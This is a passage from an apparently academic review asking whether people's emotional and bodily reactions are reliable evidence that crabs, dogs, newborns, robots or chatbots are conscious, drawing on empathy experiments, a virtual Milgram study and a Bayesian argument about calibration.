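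The proposed experiment with the struck machine needed a way to dull emotion, and acetaminophen may be one. An experimenter could give people the drug or a placebo, show them a video of someone injuring a crab or a machine, and record their skin conductance to confirm that the drug had dulled their response. The experimenter would then ask whether the crab or machine felt anything at all and, only if they said yes, how much it hurt. Another group could first watch an upsetting but unrelated film. If this unrelated distress also made people more likely to say yes, they would be mistaking their own state for evidence about the crab. Robbins and Jack would presumably expect an effect only from distress about the crab itself.

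The experiment would have to be large. If harm affects judgements of pain as weakly as it did in the first George experiment, researchers would need about 800 people for a good chance of detecting the effect, and about 3,100 for a good chance of detecting that a drug had abolished it. That many people can read a story online, but giving them a drug and attaching electrodes to their fingers is much harder. A video that moves people more than the story of George did might produce a larger effect and so require fewer participants.

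## Whether emotional responses track what others feel

Feeling distress may lead someone to think that a crab is in pain, but the distress is good evidence of pain only if such reactions vary with what other beings feel. To test this, researchers need an independent way of knowing what the other being feels. People can say what they feel, so the best evidence is about responses to other people.

### Scoring empathic accuracy

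Psychologists call the ability to judge correctly what another person is feeling *empathic accuracy*. To measure it, they often film someone talking, then have her watch the film and turn a dial to show how she felt from moment to moment. An observer watches the same film and turns a dial to show how he thinks she felt. The closer his record is to hers, the more accurate he is.

Researchers can compare the records by correlation or by adding up squared errors, and the results may differ. Suppose the speaker rates her discomfort at four moments as 1, 2, 3 and 2, and the observer guesses 2, 3, 4 and 3. His guesses rise and fall exactly with her ratings, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible. But every guess is one point too high, so the squared errors add up to 4, while perfect guesses would score 0. Correlation depends on how well he follows changes in her discomfort, while squared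 errors also depend on how accurately he judges its level.

Both methods assume the speaker's report is accurate, and neither tests whether she felt anything. A good score also does not prove that the observer learned much from watching her. Most people are nervous when they begin a speech and relax as it goes on, so an observer who knew this could do better than chance without watching her.

### Matching a body and following a feeling

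In Levenson and Ruef's *Empathy: A physiological substrate* (1992), 31 people watched films of married couples talking for 15 minutes and used a dial to rate how one of the spouses was feeling. The researchers had recorded the spouses' bodily activity during the conversation, and they took the same measurements from the observers as they watched. Observers judged negative feelings most accurately when their own bodily activity rose and fell with the spouse's. This matching made no difference to how accurately they judged positive feelings, but they judged those more accurately when their own heart and circulation were calm.

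This small experiment had a large influence, partly because it was so laborious that nobody repeated it for decades. *I feel you* (Zerwas, Springstein and colleagues, 2021) came close to repeating it, and also separated two easily confused ways an observer's body can respond to a speaker. It may match the speaker's body, so that their hearts speed up together, or it may follow the speaker's feelings, so that the observer's heart speeds up when the speaker feels worse. A speaker's heart may race because she is standing up and talking loudly, even as she begins to enjoy herself. If an observer's heart races too, it has matched her body but is a poor guide to her mood.

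A person's response can also indicate what someone else feels without resembling that person's response. *Shared hearts and minds* (Qaiser et al., 2023) distinguishes concordant synchrony, in which two people's arousal changes in the same direction, from discordant synchrony, in which it changes in opposite directions. If a nurse's heart reliably slowed whenever a patient became more upset, her pulse would indicate his distress as well as if it reliably sped up.

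Zerwas and colleagues tested 48 pairs of female friends. Each woman had two minutes to prepare a three-minute speech on why her communication skills suited her to an invented job, believing that a panel of experts would judge the recording. She later watched her own speech and rated how she had felt, then watched her friend's and rated how her friend had felt. Sensors recorded her skin conductance, heartbeat, pulse and skin temperature throughout. Because bodies can take several seconds to respond, the researchers calculated each correlation at delays of 0 to 15 seconds and kept the highest.

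The women were fairly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.34 between their ratings and their friends' own. Their skin conductance also seemed to match their friends' closely, with an average correlation of 0.64. But the average correlation was still 0.58 when each woman was compared with a random participant whose speech she had not been watching. Most of the apparent match therefore came from the shared task, and perhaps from keeping only the best of 16 correlations.

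Women whose bodily responses more closely followed their friends' reported feelings were more accurate, on all four measures the researchers analysed. Women whose bodies more closely matched their friends' bodies were not. The link with reported feelings held after the researchers allowed for how strongly each woman reacted and how close the friends were. When they also allowed for the links between random pairs, the result became marginal for heart rate and for the size of the pulse in the finger, but remained clear for skin conductance.

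This is the best evidence here that arousal is related to knowing how another person feels, but it does not show that the women used their arousal to find out. Zerwas and colleagues point out that a woman may become tense because she realises that her friend is miserable. Skin conductance also correlated with the friend's feelings at only 0.23 on average, accounting for about 5% of the variation, so a woman who relied on her own arousal to judge her friend's mood would often be wrong.

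The disagreement with Levenson and Ruef may be due to differences in design. Their observers judged strangers in conversation, while the friends had all just given the same kind of speech and could draw on how it had felt. The original finding may also have been partly luck, since it came from only 31 people.

Matched arousal can carry other useful information. *Physiological synchrony predicts observational threat learning in humans* (Pärnamets, Espinosa and Olsson, 2020) reports an experiment with 69 pairs of strangers seated side by side. In each pair, a demonstrator looked at two images and received electric shocks on four of the six appearances of one image. The observer received no shocks and had to work out from the demonstrator's reactions which image was dangerous. The observer then saw the images again, after a warning that the same one would now bring shocks. Observers whose skin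 conductance had synchronized more closely with the demonstrator's later sweated more at the dangerous image relative to the safe one. Random pairings of participants showed no such relationship.

Sharing the demonstrator's arousal may have helped the observers learn, or paying attention may have increased both the sharing and the learning. Either way, they learned which image to fear, and this fits Decety's suggestion that people respond to another's pain as a sign of danger. They could have learned this without any idea of what the shock felt like to the demonstrator.

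*Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions* reports that observers' skin conductance and heartbeat followed those of a person in pain as closely when they watched a recording as when they watched a live video call. The person in a recording may have stopped hurting long ago. An observer's body can respond only to the signs that reach it, so a good enough imitation of those signs should produce the same response.

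### Clapping in time

If being in tune with someone helps people understand them, putting people in tune should make them better at judging each other's emotions. Basile, Lecce and van Vugt (2022), in *Synchrony During Online Encounters Affects Social Affiliation and Theory of Mind*, tested this with 126 young adults, who each met a stranger by video call. Some pairs clapped for three minutes to the same metronome beat, some clapped to different beats, and some made small talk. Each person then described a happy and an unhappy event from their life. Afterwards they watched the recording, which the researcher stopped eight times so that they could rate their own emotions and their partner's.

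People who had clapped in time felt closer to their partners than those who had clapped out of time (3.58 against 2.26 on a seven-point scale). But they were no better at judging their partners' emotions, with an average accuracy score of 0.87 in both groups. A further analysis gave moderate evidence that clapping in time made no difference to accuracy. This does not contradict Levenson and Ruef, because people can clap together without their hearts or sweat glands doing the same thing. Nearly a third of the clappers also noticed problems with their internet connection, which would have spoiled the timing.

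The same participants watched short films of moving triangles and wrote down what happened. Those who had clapped in time described the triangles as having more complex intentions than those who had clapped out of time (7.38 against 6.17 out of 10). Three minutes of moving together apparently led people to see more of a mind in shapes that have none, but did not help them read the person they had moved with. This suggests that people can feel connected without judging correctly. The result needs repeating, though, because it concerns intentions rather than experiences, and a questionnaire about the partner's mental states showed no such difference.

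### Empathy and evolutionary distance

Animals cannot rate their own feelings, but researchers can still ask which animals people respond to most, and whether those are the animals most likely to have experiences.

In 2008 Westbury and Neumann showed people films of humans, other primates, four-legged mammals and birds being victimised. They measured skin conductance and the activity of muscles used in frowning, and predicted stronger responses to victims more closely related to humans. According to *Mirroring the emotions of others by autonomic system* (2017), the results confirmed the prediction, and skin conductance in particular was lower for victims more distantly related to humans.

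Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, covered much more of the living world, but measured choices instead of bodily responses. About 3,500 people took an online survey with photographs of 52 species, including fungi and plants. Each person saw 22 pairs. Some people chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, and others chose the one they would save if both were in danger of death. A species' score was the probability that people would choose it over another species picked at random.

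Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91. They were lower for species whose ancestors separated from those of humans longer ago, but only up to about 611 million years (with a margin of error from 518 to 703 million). Beyond that, more distant relatives scored no lower. All jawed vertebrates separated from humans more recently than this, while insects, fungi and plants separated earlier. Compassion scores, from the question about saving a life, ranged from 0.08 to 0.79 and followed a similar curve. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87.

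The empathy question is not quite about consciousness. Someone shown a mushroom and an oak had to choose one, even if she thought that neither felt anything. People can also be sure that an animal has experiences without knowing what they are like, as Nagel's example of the bat shows. The compassion question is even further from consciousness, since people can want to save an old tree without believing that it feels anything. The oak got a much higher compassion score than its empathy score would suggest, and the tick got a much lower one.

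### Whether resemblance is a guide to experience

Part of the decline in emotional response with evolutionary distance from humans is probably justified. A chimpanzee is much more likely to be conscious than a mussel, and people who relied on their emotional responses would get that comparison right. Close relatives of humans have brains like human brains, so there is better reason to think they have experiences.

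Miralles and colleagues explain the scores differently. They think people respond to visible features that they recognise as similar to their own, and that close relatives have more of these features. Their evidence includes sea squirts, which are more closely related to humans than any insect is, but which people scored as low as jellyfish, fungi and plants. An adult sea squirt looks like a small bag fixed to a rock, with no recognisable front or back.

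This is good evidence that people respond to resemblance rather than relatedness, but the response may still be right about sea squirts, whose nervous systems are very simple. Resemblance also has some value as a guide. An animal's main sense organs, and the nerve cells that serve them, are usually in its head, so a creature with a recognisable head is more likely to have something like a brain.

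Resemblance is a worse guide when an animal's appearance and nervous system suggest different conclusions. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, mentions rats, bats and hyenas as mammals that many people find repellent. Rats are closer relatives of humans than dogs are, and nothing about their brains suggests they are less likely to feel pain. A person who winces for an injured dog but not an injured rat is responding to something other than the probability that the animal is suffering.

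Octopuses and mussels are both molluscs, so they are equally distant relatives of humans. An octopus has a far larger nervous system than a mussel, and Crook's experiment gives some reason to think that it feels pain. According to Ragusa, octopuses arouse more concern than their distance from humans would predict, because their problem-solving and play impress people. This counts in favour of empathy, since those abilities are possible signs of a mind. It also suggests that people would feel more after watching the animal for an hour than they do when they see a photograph of it.

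### Misreading dogs

Although dogs have lived with humans for thousands of years, *Visual perception of emotion cues in dogs* concludes that people are generally quite poor at classifying dogs' facial expressions and postures. Many owners also believe that their dogs feel guilty after misbehaving, but *Owners' Beliefs regarding the Emotional Capabilities of Their Dogs and Cats* cites evidence that the "guilty" look may be a reaction to the owner's scolding. An owner who softens at that look may be responding to fear or appeasement rather than guilt.

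People also judge a dog's mood more by its situation than by what it is doing, Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne found. Their study, described in Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong*, used videos Molinaro filmed of her father with his dog. Using the situation is often sensible, because a dog that has just seen a treat is probably pleased. But it leads to errors when an observer imagines how *she* would feel in the situation and stops looking at the dog.

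*Paw-spective shift* (Molinaro and Wynne, 2025) tested whether people project their own moods onto dogs. About 300 students saw pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures before watching nine short clips of dogs. The pictures had a large effect on the students' moods but none on how happy or agitated they thought the dogs were. In a second experiment, the pictures were of dogs, and the effect was the opposite of projection. Students who had seen the cheerful pictures rated the dogs in the clips as sadder, perhaps because the dogs in the clips looked subdued by comparison. People therefore don't seem to readily project unrelated feelings onto dogs, at least when the feelings are mild and they are asked to rate an animal carefully.

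### Misreading calls

Scheumann, Hasting and colleagues (2014), in *The Voice of Emotion across Species*, compared what people feel when they hear an animal with what they think the animal feels. They played 28 young men 192 short recordings of human infants, dogs, chimpanzees and tree shrews (small mammals that look rather like squirrels). Half the recordings came from conflicts and half from friendly situations such as play, tickling or courtship. The men first rated how each sound made them feel, without knowing that every sound came from a living thing. After learning this, they heard the sounds again and rated how good or bad the situation was for the caller.

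The men judged infants' calls correctly. They also recognised that dogs and chimpanzees in conflicts were in a bad situation, but rated these animals' friendly calls as neither good nor bad. But the tree shrews' angry calls sounded pleasant to them, probably because many took them for birdsong, and they thought the callers were in a good situation. The tree shrews' friendly calls reminded them of traffic, machinery or a horse-drawn carriage, and they tended to rate these calls as negative.

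Across the eight kinds of call, the men's own feelings correlated closely with their judgements of the animal (0.91). With the tree shrews, a pleasant feeling probably led them to the wrong answer. But the men felt nothing in particular when they heard chimpanzees scream, and still knew that something was wrong. Knowledge seems to have mattered more than feeling. The men recognised only about 7% of the chimpanzee laughter as coming from a primate, and one biology student, who had studied chimpanzee behaviour on a course the week before, accounted for most of that. He recognised all of the laughter and judged it correctly.

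Scheumann and colleagues also found no correlation between how a kind of call made the men feel and how often they judged it correctly. This was a weak test, because there would be no correlation even if feelings were a perfect guide. Angry calls would then feel bad and friendly calls would feel good, and the men would judge both equally well.

Other evidence is more favourable to human listeners. *Humans recognize affective cues in primate vocalizations* reports that people could recognise emotional information in the calls of chimpanzees, bonobos and macaques, though there was no clear evidence that they did better with species more closely related to humans. *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* lists empathy among the factors that help people recognise emotion in animals. More empathic people may be guided by what they feel, or they may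 just listen more carefully.

All these experiments compare people's judgments with the situation in which the animal called, because the animal can't report what, if anything, it felt. They test whether a listener can tell a fight from a game, which a listener could do perfectly even if the animal had no experiences.

### The amoeba

Herbert Spencer Jennings, who studied single-celled organisms in the early twentieth century, suggested in a remark quoted by LeDoux that if the amoeba were a large animal that people met in everyday life, they would immediately credit it with pleasure, pain, hunger and desire. An amoeba creeps after its food, engulfs it and withdraws from things that harm it. Most people would probably flinch if they saw someone step on a dog-sized animal that behaved this way.

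The real amoeba does all this on a microscope slide, and hardly anyone minds. Its size and distance from daily life affect people's responses, but magnifying it would not give it experiences. Speed has a similar effect. A climbing bean seems inert to someone walking past, but in a sped-up film it gropes for a support as though it wanted one.

Few scientists believe that an amoeba, a single cell with no nervous system, feels anything. Even if it did, and people would notice if they could see it better, someone would still have to explain why people's emotional responses were reliable for a magnified amoeba but not for a magnified drop of oil, which can also creep and divide.

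### Operating on newborns

Emotional responses have sometimes been right when expert opinion was wrong. Until the 1980s, surgeons operated on many newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. They often kept the baby still with a drug that paralysed its muscles but did not relieve pain. Doctors avoided anaesthetics partly because they could kill a frail baby. Many also believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for pain, so they dismissed crying and pulling away as reflexes. Parents and nurses who heard babies scream during minor procedures had good grounds for thinking the babies were in pain.

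In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues reported a trial of fentanyl, a strong painkiller, in premature babies who needed heart surgery. The babies who received it had much smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications than those who did not. Medical practice changed, and hardly any doctor now doubts that newborns can feel pain.

People who trusted their response to the crying would have treated these babies better than people who trusted the theory. The case is a strong warning against dismissing a powerful and widespread response because of a theory that nobody has tested properly. But it was also a favourable case for empathy. Babies are human and their nervous systems are developing into ones that certainly support pain, so there were good reasons to expect them to feel pain even before anyone heard them cry. Humans have also had every opportunity to learn what babies'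 cries mean. Our emotional responses may be much less reliable for crabs.

The doctors changed their minds because of hormones and complications, not because of the crying. A determined sceptic could have called the hormonal changes and complications unconscious reactions too. During the operations, the paralysing drug prevented every movement and sound that might have upset the surgeon. He could feel calm looking at a motionless baby, but his calm was no evidence that the baby was comfortable.

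### How much a reaction should change a judgement

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how far a reaction should change someone's mind. Suppose a biologist finds an unfamiliar creature and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is conscious. She pokes it, it squirms, and she feels a pang of distress. Two rates determine what she should conclude: how often she has such a reaction to beings that are conscious, and how often she has it to beings that are not. If *p* is the probability she started with, then

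probability after a reaction = (*p* × rate for conscious beings) ÷ [(*p* × rate for conscious beings) + ((1 − *p*) × rate for non-conscious beings)].

If she reacts to 90% of conscious beings and 10% of non-conscious ones, the result is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90. The table gives this case and two others, all with invented rates.

| Reacts to conscious beings | Reacts to non-conscious beings | Probability after a reaction | Probability after no reaction |
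|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.46 |

An observer's distress is weak evidence that a being is conscious if she reacts to non-conscious beings almost as often as to conscious ones. Suppose she reacts to 80% of conscious beings and 70% of non-conscious ones. Her distress should then raise the probability she assigns to the being's consciousness only from 0.50 to 0.53. Machines built to provoke emotional reactions could put people in this position.

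The last row, where she feels nothing for 80% of the conscious beings she meets and for 95% of the others, may be closer to how people respond to fish and insects. Her lack of feeling is then very weak evidence, lowering the probability only to 0.46. Feeling something is stronger evidence, because she rarely reacts to beings that are not conscious. An angler's indifference to a trout may therefore be weaker evidence than his friend's distress.

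The starting probability also matters. If the biologist had started with a 10% probability that the creature was conscious, even the best detector in the table would have raised it only to 50%. This is why the same cry should leave us more confident that a baby is conscious than that a doll is.

She must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she felt distress only because the creature squirmed, and she has already taken the squirming into account, her distress adds no new evidence. It adds some only if she is responding to a detail she has not noticed or cannot describe, such as a slight change in the rhythm of the creature's movements. An experienced vet may well have such responses, and it would be worth asking what triggered them.

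### The calibration problem

To use the formula, the biologist needs real error rates. The maker of a pregnancy test finds these by trying the test on women whose doctors already know whether they are pregnant. To find the error rates of an emotional response, researchers would already have to know which beings in a sample were conscious.

Researchers could start by testing how well people's emotional responses track what other humans feel. A person having a major epileptic seizure may cry out and convulse, which is terrible to watch, but is usually unconscious and remembers nothing. A patient who wakes during surgery under a paralysing drug may be in agony and show no sign of it. Researchers could measure how people respond to films of both and compare those responses with what the patients later say, to estimate how often the responses are misleading. The estimate would be imperfect, because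 a patient who reports nothing may have suffered and forgotten.

Applying findings about humans to an octopus would require assuming that people's emotional responses are as reliable for octopuses as for humans. The evidence on tree shrews and dogs gives little reason to expect this. To check it, researchers would already have to know which of the octopus's states were conscious, which is what they hoped the responses would help them find out.

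LeDoux explains why conscious responses are harder to tell from unconscious ones in animals than in people. An experimenter can flash a picture so briefly that a person sincerely denies seeing it, although her skin conductance or choice of button shows that her brain has processed it. The experimenter can use what she says to tell whether she responded consciously. An animal can give only the kinds of response that a person may give unconsciously, so the experimenter has no verbal report to compare them with.

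Experts can agree about what an animal feels and still be wrong. *Visual perception of emotion cues in dogs* warns that researchers often choose pictures of a "happy dog" because experts agree that it looks happy, although the experts may have learned what a happy dog looks like from the same popular idea as everyone else. An observer who agrees with them gets a high score, even though they may all be mistaken.

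Researchers could instead compare emotional responses with other markers, such as whether an injured animal will give something up to reach a painkiller. If people's distress were stronger for animals that pass such tests, it might serve as a quick guide to untested animals. But researchers could not show that it was more accurate than the markers, because they could not use people's distress to decide which was right when the two disagreed.

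## Emotional responses to robots and chatbots

People can react strongly to robots and computer-generated characters that they firmly believe feel nothing. These cases differ from that of an octopus, where it is hard to say when distress on its behalf is a mistake because nobody knows for certain what it feels. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments in which someone appears to hurt a machine or a virtual person.

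### Giving shocks to a virtual woman

In the 1960s Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a stranger each time he answered a question wrong. The volunteers did not know that the stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of them continued to the highest voltage. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated the procedure in virtual reality with a computer-generated woman, so every participant knew nobody would be hurt.

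Of the 34 participants, 23 saw and heard the woman throughout. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds at the start and then only read her answers as text, which included no protests. She gave 20 wrong answers in about ten minutes, and each time the participant was supposed to turn up the voltage and press a button. The participants who could see and hear her watched her show more and more discomfort, shout that she wanted to stop, and slump forward at the second-to-last shock.

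All 11 people in the text group gave every shock, while 6 of the 23 who could see the woman stopped early. Twelve of the 23 had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. Skin conductance was higher in the group who could see her, mainly during the later shocks. That group's average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end, whereas the text group's rose from 78 to 82 and then fell back to 79. When the woman stared and said nothing after one question, the participants who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before calling this a wrong answer, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of those who could see her read the question out again.

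The two groups differed in two ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the sight of the woman or her protests had the greater effect. Five of the twelve who wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well, which may have influenced them. The researchers left out four other people, including one who had stopped after only five shocks.

Slater and colleagues suggest that participants knew explicitly that nobody was in pain, but knew "implicitly" that they were causing distress. Since there was no distress to know about, the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term *alief* fits better. An alief is an automatic tendency to respond as if something were so, whatever the person believes. For example, a tourist on a glass platform above a canyon may tremble even though she is sure the glass will hold.

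### Dinosaurs, hands and faces

A robot does not have to look human to produce an emotional response. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues reported showing people videos of someone treating Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur, either affectionately or violently. According to Gizmodo, 40 people took part, and the violent scenes produced strong physiological arousal.

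The same group also scanned the brains of 14 people for *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, in work they published more fully in 2014. The participants watched videos of someone being kind or cruel to a human, a robot or an inanimate object. According to Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the human wore green to match the green robot and a green box. Later papers describe the results differently. *Can You Activate Me?* (Manzi, Di Dio and colleagues, 2021) reports that areas linked to emotional resonance responded no differently to violence against the human than to violence against the robot. *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments* (Hapuarachchi, Higashihata and colleagues, 2023) says that the activity was similar in kind but stronger for the human. With 14 participants, failing to find a difference would be weak evidence that there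 was none.

Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 students as they looked at photographs of a human or robot hand. In each photograph, a knife or similar object either cut a finger or lay a short distance away. Between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the brain response was larger for cut fingers than for uncut ones, whether the hand was human or robotic. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, cutting made a clear difference only for human hands, but the difference in this effect between human and robot hands was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079).

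Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people can feel a robot's pain, but the late response may have a more ordinary explanation. The students sometimes had to say whether a picture was painful, so they had a reason to check whether the blade was touching the finger on both human and robot hands. The robot hand also had the same shape as the human one. When the students later rated the pictures, cutting changed their ratings of pain and unpleasantness more for human hands than for robot hands.

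In a more recent experiment, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, edited photographs of ten people and ten robots so that a needle seemed to pierce each face. They first asked 63 people online for words describing what each face was feeling. "Pain" was the most common answer for both the pierced human faces (167 uses) and the pierced robot faces (179 uses), although the instructions had invited people to name a feeling. "Broken" was also among the ten most common answers for robots.

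Another 39 people then rated the faces for pain while sensors on their foreheads measured blood flow in the front of the brain. They gave higher ratings to pierced faces than to untouched ones, and to humans than to robots. Their brain responses did not differ between humans and robots, or between pierced and untouched faces. Since the sensors did not detect a response to pain even in human faces, the results cannot show that the brain treats human and robot pain alike. However, Chin and colleagues found that people who say they are easily upset by others' distress had more activity in one area when they saw pierced faces, whether human or robot.

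Some of these responses may also fade. Manzi and colleagues suggest that people respond automatically to a robot at first, and less once they have learned what it can and cannot do. If so, a half-hour experiment would measure their responses at their strongest.

### Embarrassment and eye contact

Scenes of pain are likely to trigger an automatic response, because a needle or a knife is alarming wherever it is pointing. Hapuarachchi and colleagues studied embarrassment instead. In virtual reality, 24 participants, 22 of them men, watched a human or a robot character walk into a door, stumble in a crowd, doze off in class or dance badly in front of an audience. Participants felt more embarrassed during these scenes than during uneventful ones, even when the character was a robot. They thought the robot was embarrassed too, though less than the human.

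The bodily evidence was weaker. Noise and technical faults spoiled the skin conductance data from 7 of the 24 participants. Among the other 17, embarrassing scenes tended to raise skin conductance more when the character was human, but this difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.098).

People can feel embarrassed for someone without thinking that he is embarrassed. A guest can feel this way about a speaker who has no idea that his shirt is undone, and she might feel the same way about a robot. People who feel embarrassed for a robot therefore need not assume that it knows others are watching and can judge itself, although the researchers argue that they must. The ratings of the robot's own embarrassment are better evidence of what participants attributed to it.

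Eye contact produced a clearer bodily response. In *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds*, Linnunsalo and Hietanen (2026) had 113 people look at NAO, a small humanoid robot, through a window that turned clear for three seconds at a time. Skin conductance responses were larger when the robot faced them than when it faced away. The standardized effect was 0.24, about half the 0.47 found in a separate group who looked at a human. The researchers had to exclude the skin conductance data of 12 of the 113.

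Participants also watched the robot and a human look at each other. Their skin conductance did not rise, although it did when the other group watched two humans make eye contact. But the muscle that produces a smile became more active and the muscle that produces a frown became less active, which did not happen in the other group. If a researcher had recorded only one of these signals, their conclusion about whether the robot mattered to the observer could have depended on which one they chose.

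People's arousal at eye contact with another person depends partly on whether they think that person can see them. Linnunsalo and Hietanen also describe earlier findings that a direct gaze does not raise skin conductance more than an averted one if participants are looking at a photograph, or believe that a one-way window hides them from the other person. Before the experiment with NAO, the robot greeted each participant and turned its head to follow them around the room. Participants may have responded to its gaze because they believed, correctly, that it could detect them. They could believe this without thinking that it had visual experiences, as many people did about Jimmy, the simple robot that picked out coloured boxes.

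### What the gap between reaction and belief shows

A bodily reaction is not sufficient for judging that something is conscious. Slater's participants sweated and hesitated, but they knew all along that the virtual woman was not real and did not judge that she was in pain.

The evidence is less clear if attributing consciousness includes *treating* something as conscious. A participant who read the question out again was giving the woman another chance to avoid a shock, which makes sense only if a shock would be bad for her. Most participants then shocked her anyway, but this doesn't rule out their treating her as conscious, because 65% of the volunteers in one version of Milgram's experiment went to the end even though they thought the pain was real. So, like the child who tucks in a doll, some of Slater's participants may have treated the woman as conscious while denying that she was.

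These findings show that an emotional reaction is not enough to make people attribute consciousness, but they do not show that people can attribute it without one. To show that, researchers need people who regard something as conscious and feel nothing, such as the calm vet or psychopathic offenders who can say that a weeping woman is sad. Robbins and Jack can accept all the robot experiments, because their phenomenal stance requires a person to attribute experiences as well as to respond with feeling, and Slater's participants responded with feeling without attributing experiences.

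Whether the reaction is an error depends on the machine. The virtual woman consisted of animation and an actor's recorded voice, and there is no serious reason to think that she suffered. A participant who felt sorry for her but still believed that she felt nothing made no false judgement, although his pity did not fit its object. If a later robot could feel pain, an onlooker who winced when someone hit it but believed that it felt nothing would be reacting appropriately despite his false belief. When people pity something that they believe feels nothing, the pity and the belief cannot both fit the facts, but the conflict does not show which of them is wrong.

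### Pity for fictional characters

People are used to this kind of conflict from novels and films. In 1975 the philosopher Colin Radford asked how readers can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina when they know she never existed. Kendall Walton replied that they are playing a game of make-believe. He argued that a man who grips his seat as green slime advances across a cinema screen is not really afraid, because he has no inclination to run away or warn anyone.

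By that test, Slater's participants did more than watch a story. Two emphasized the right answers to help the woman, and six left before the end. Slater and colleagues similarly point out that viewers may scream at a horror film but do not expect to change what happens in it, whereas the participants decided whether the woman received another shock. The difference is smaller for video games, in which players can also spare or kill a character, and people sometimes walk out of upsetting films too.

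In 2009, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn proposed that people empathize with objects, as well as with characters in stories, through *imaginative perception*. When a robot droops its head, it resembles a dejected person enough that an onlooker imagines seeing one, while still seeing that it is a robot. The onlooker can therefore feel empathy involuntarily without believing that the robot is dejected. Misselhorn used the same idea to explain the *uncanny valley*, the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. In her account, the likeness is so close that the onlooker repeatedly starts to take the robot for a person and has to stop.

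Her account fits reactions to Pleo and the robot hand well, but it fits eye contact less well. A person behind a one-way window could easily imagine that the man facing her can see her, yet her arousal is no longer higher when he looks towards her than when he looks away. Some reactions seem to depend on what people imagine, and others on what they believe.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo write in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that strong feelings about a fictional character are usually harmless because people confine them to the fiction. Some people cry more at the film *Grave of the Fireflies* than at anything in their own lives, and players mourn characters in the game *Baldur's Gate 3*. A user could mourn an AI companion in the same way, provided that the user's ordinary attitudes return when the play ends. If the companion has the moral status of a toaster, the user's feelings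 about it the next day should reflect that.

This is a sensible test, but it is hard to apply to chatbots. Unlike a film, which ends, a companion chatbot may send a message at breakfast, remember yesterday's argument and give advice about the user's real job, so she may never clearly stop playing.

### What people say about chatbots and how their bodies respond

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. Respondents estimated how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, defined much like phenomenal consciousness. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The means were much higher, at 16% and 12%, because some people in each group gave high probabilities. The median estimates for 2034 were 30% and 25%.

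Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, however, reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of the 300 Americans they surveyed thought it at least possible, to some degree, that ChatGPT had experiences. This result is compatible with that of Dreksler and colleagues, since someone who gives a 5% probability thinks it possible but very unlikely. Their survey was also about AI systems in general, and people may be more willing to attribute experiences to a chatbot they talk to every day. Opinions may have changed since either survey.

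There is little evidence about people's bodily responses to chatbots. Many studies of empathy with machines rely on questionnaires. *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy* (Morgante, Susinna and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of humans and robots, with between 10 and 578 participants. Six of the studies used questionnaires their researchers had designed. The review included only studies with a psychological test of empathy, so it cannot show how common bodily measures are. But *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a review of robots that both talk and touch, found that most studies used questionnaires and only a few recorded skin conductance or activity in the heart, facial muscles or brain.

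In the studies that did take bodily measurements during conversations with a computer character or chatbot, the question was usually how it affected the user:

- *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) compared an empathetic computer-generated human with a neutral one. Skin conductance rose faster with the empathetic version, and almost every measure of variation in heart rate differed. Brain recordings showed no effect, perhaps because talking made them noisy.
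- *MEM-STRESS* (2026) followed 30 people who used a chatbot to manage stress and wore a ring that recorded their heart rate. It was lower during conversations than in the hours around them. The researchers do not credit the chatbot, because they did not adjust for activity and had no comparable data from a control group. People may simply sit down to type.

Neither study measured users' bodily responses to a chatbot that seems to suffer. The studies that found arousal at apparent suffering used virtual people and robots, while the surveys asked about AI systems in general or ChatGPT. Researchers could easily combine the two methods by recording people's skin conductance while they delete a chatbot that asks them not to, and then asking how likely it is that the chatbot felt anything. Robbins and Jack would presumably expect the people who reacted most strongly to be less willing to say that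 it felt nothing. If most participants reacted but their reactions were unrelated to their answers, people would be responding to chatbots much as they did to Slater's virtual woman.

### Systems built to move people

People's emotional reactions to a chatbot would be poor evidence about its experience even if they were strong and consistent. A dog usually yelps because something has hurt it, so the yelp is evidence of how the dog feels. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many descriptions of pain, loneliness and fear, so it can produce a moving description of loneliness whether or not it has ever been lonely.

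Additional training can further weaken the connection between a chatbot's emotional language and any feelings it may have. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to produce the kinds of replies that users rate highly. If users prefer replies that sound warm, or a little hurt when the user says goodbye, the chatbot will produce more of them whether or not it feels anything. Users would then be moved about as often by a chatbot that is not conscious as by one that is, so by Bayes' theorem their reactions would be almost worthless as evidence of consciousness.

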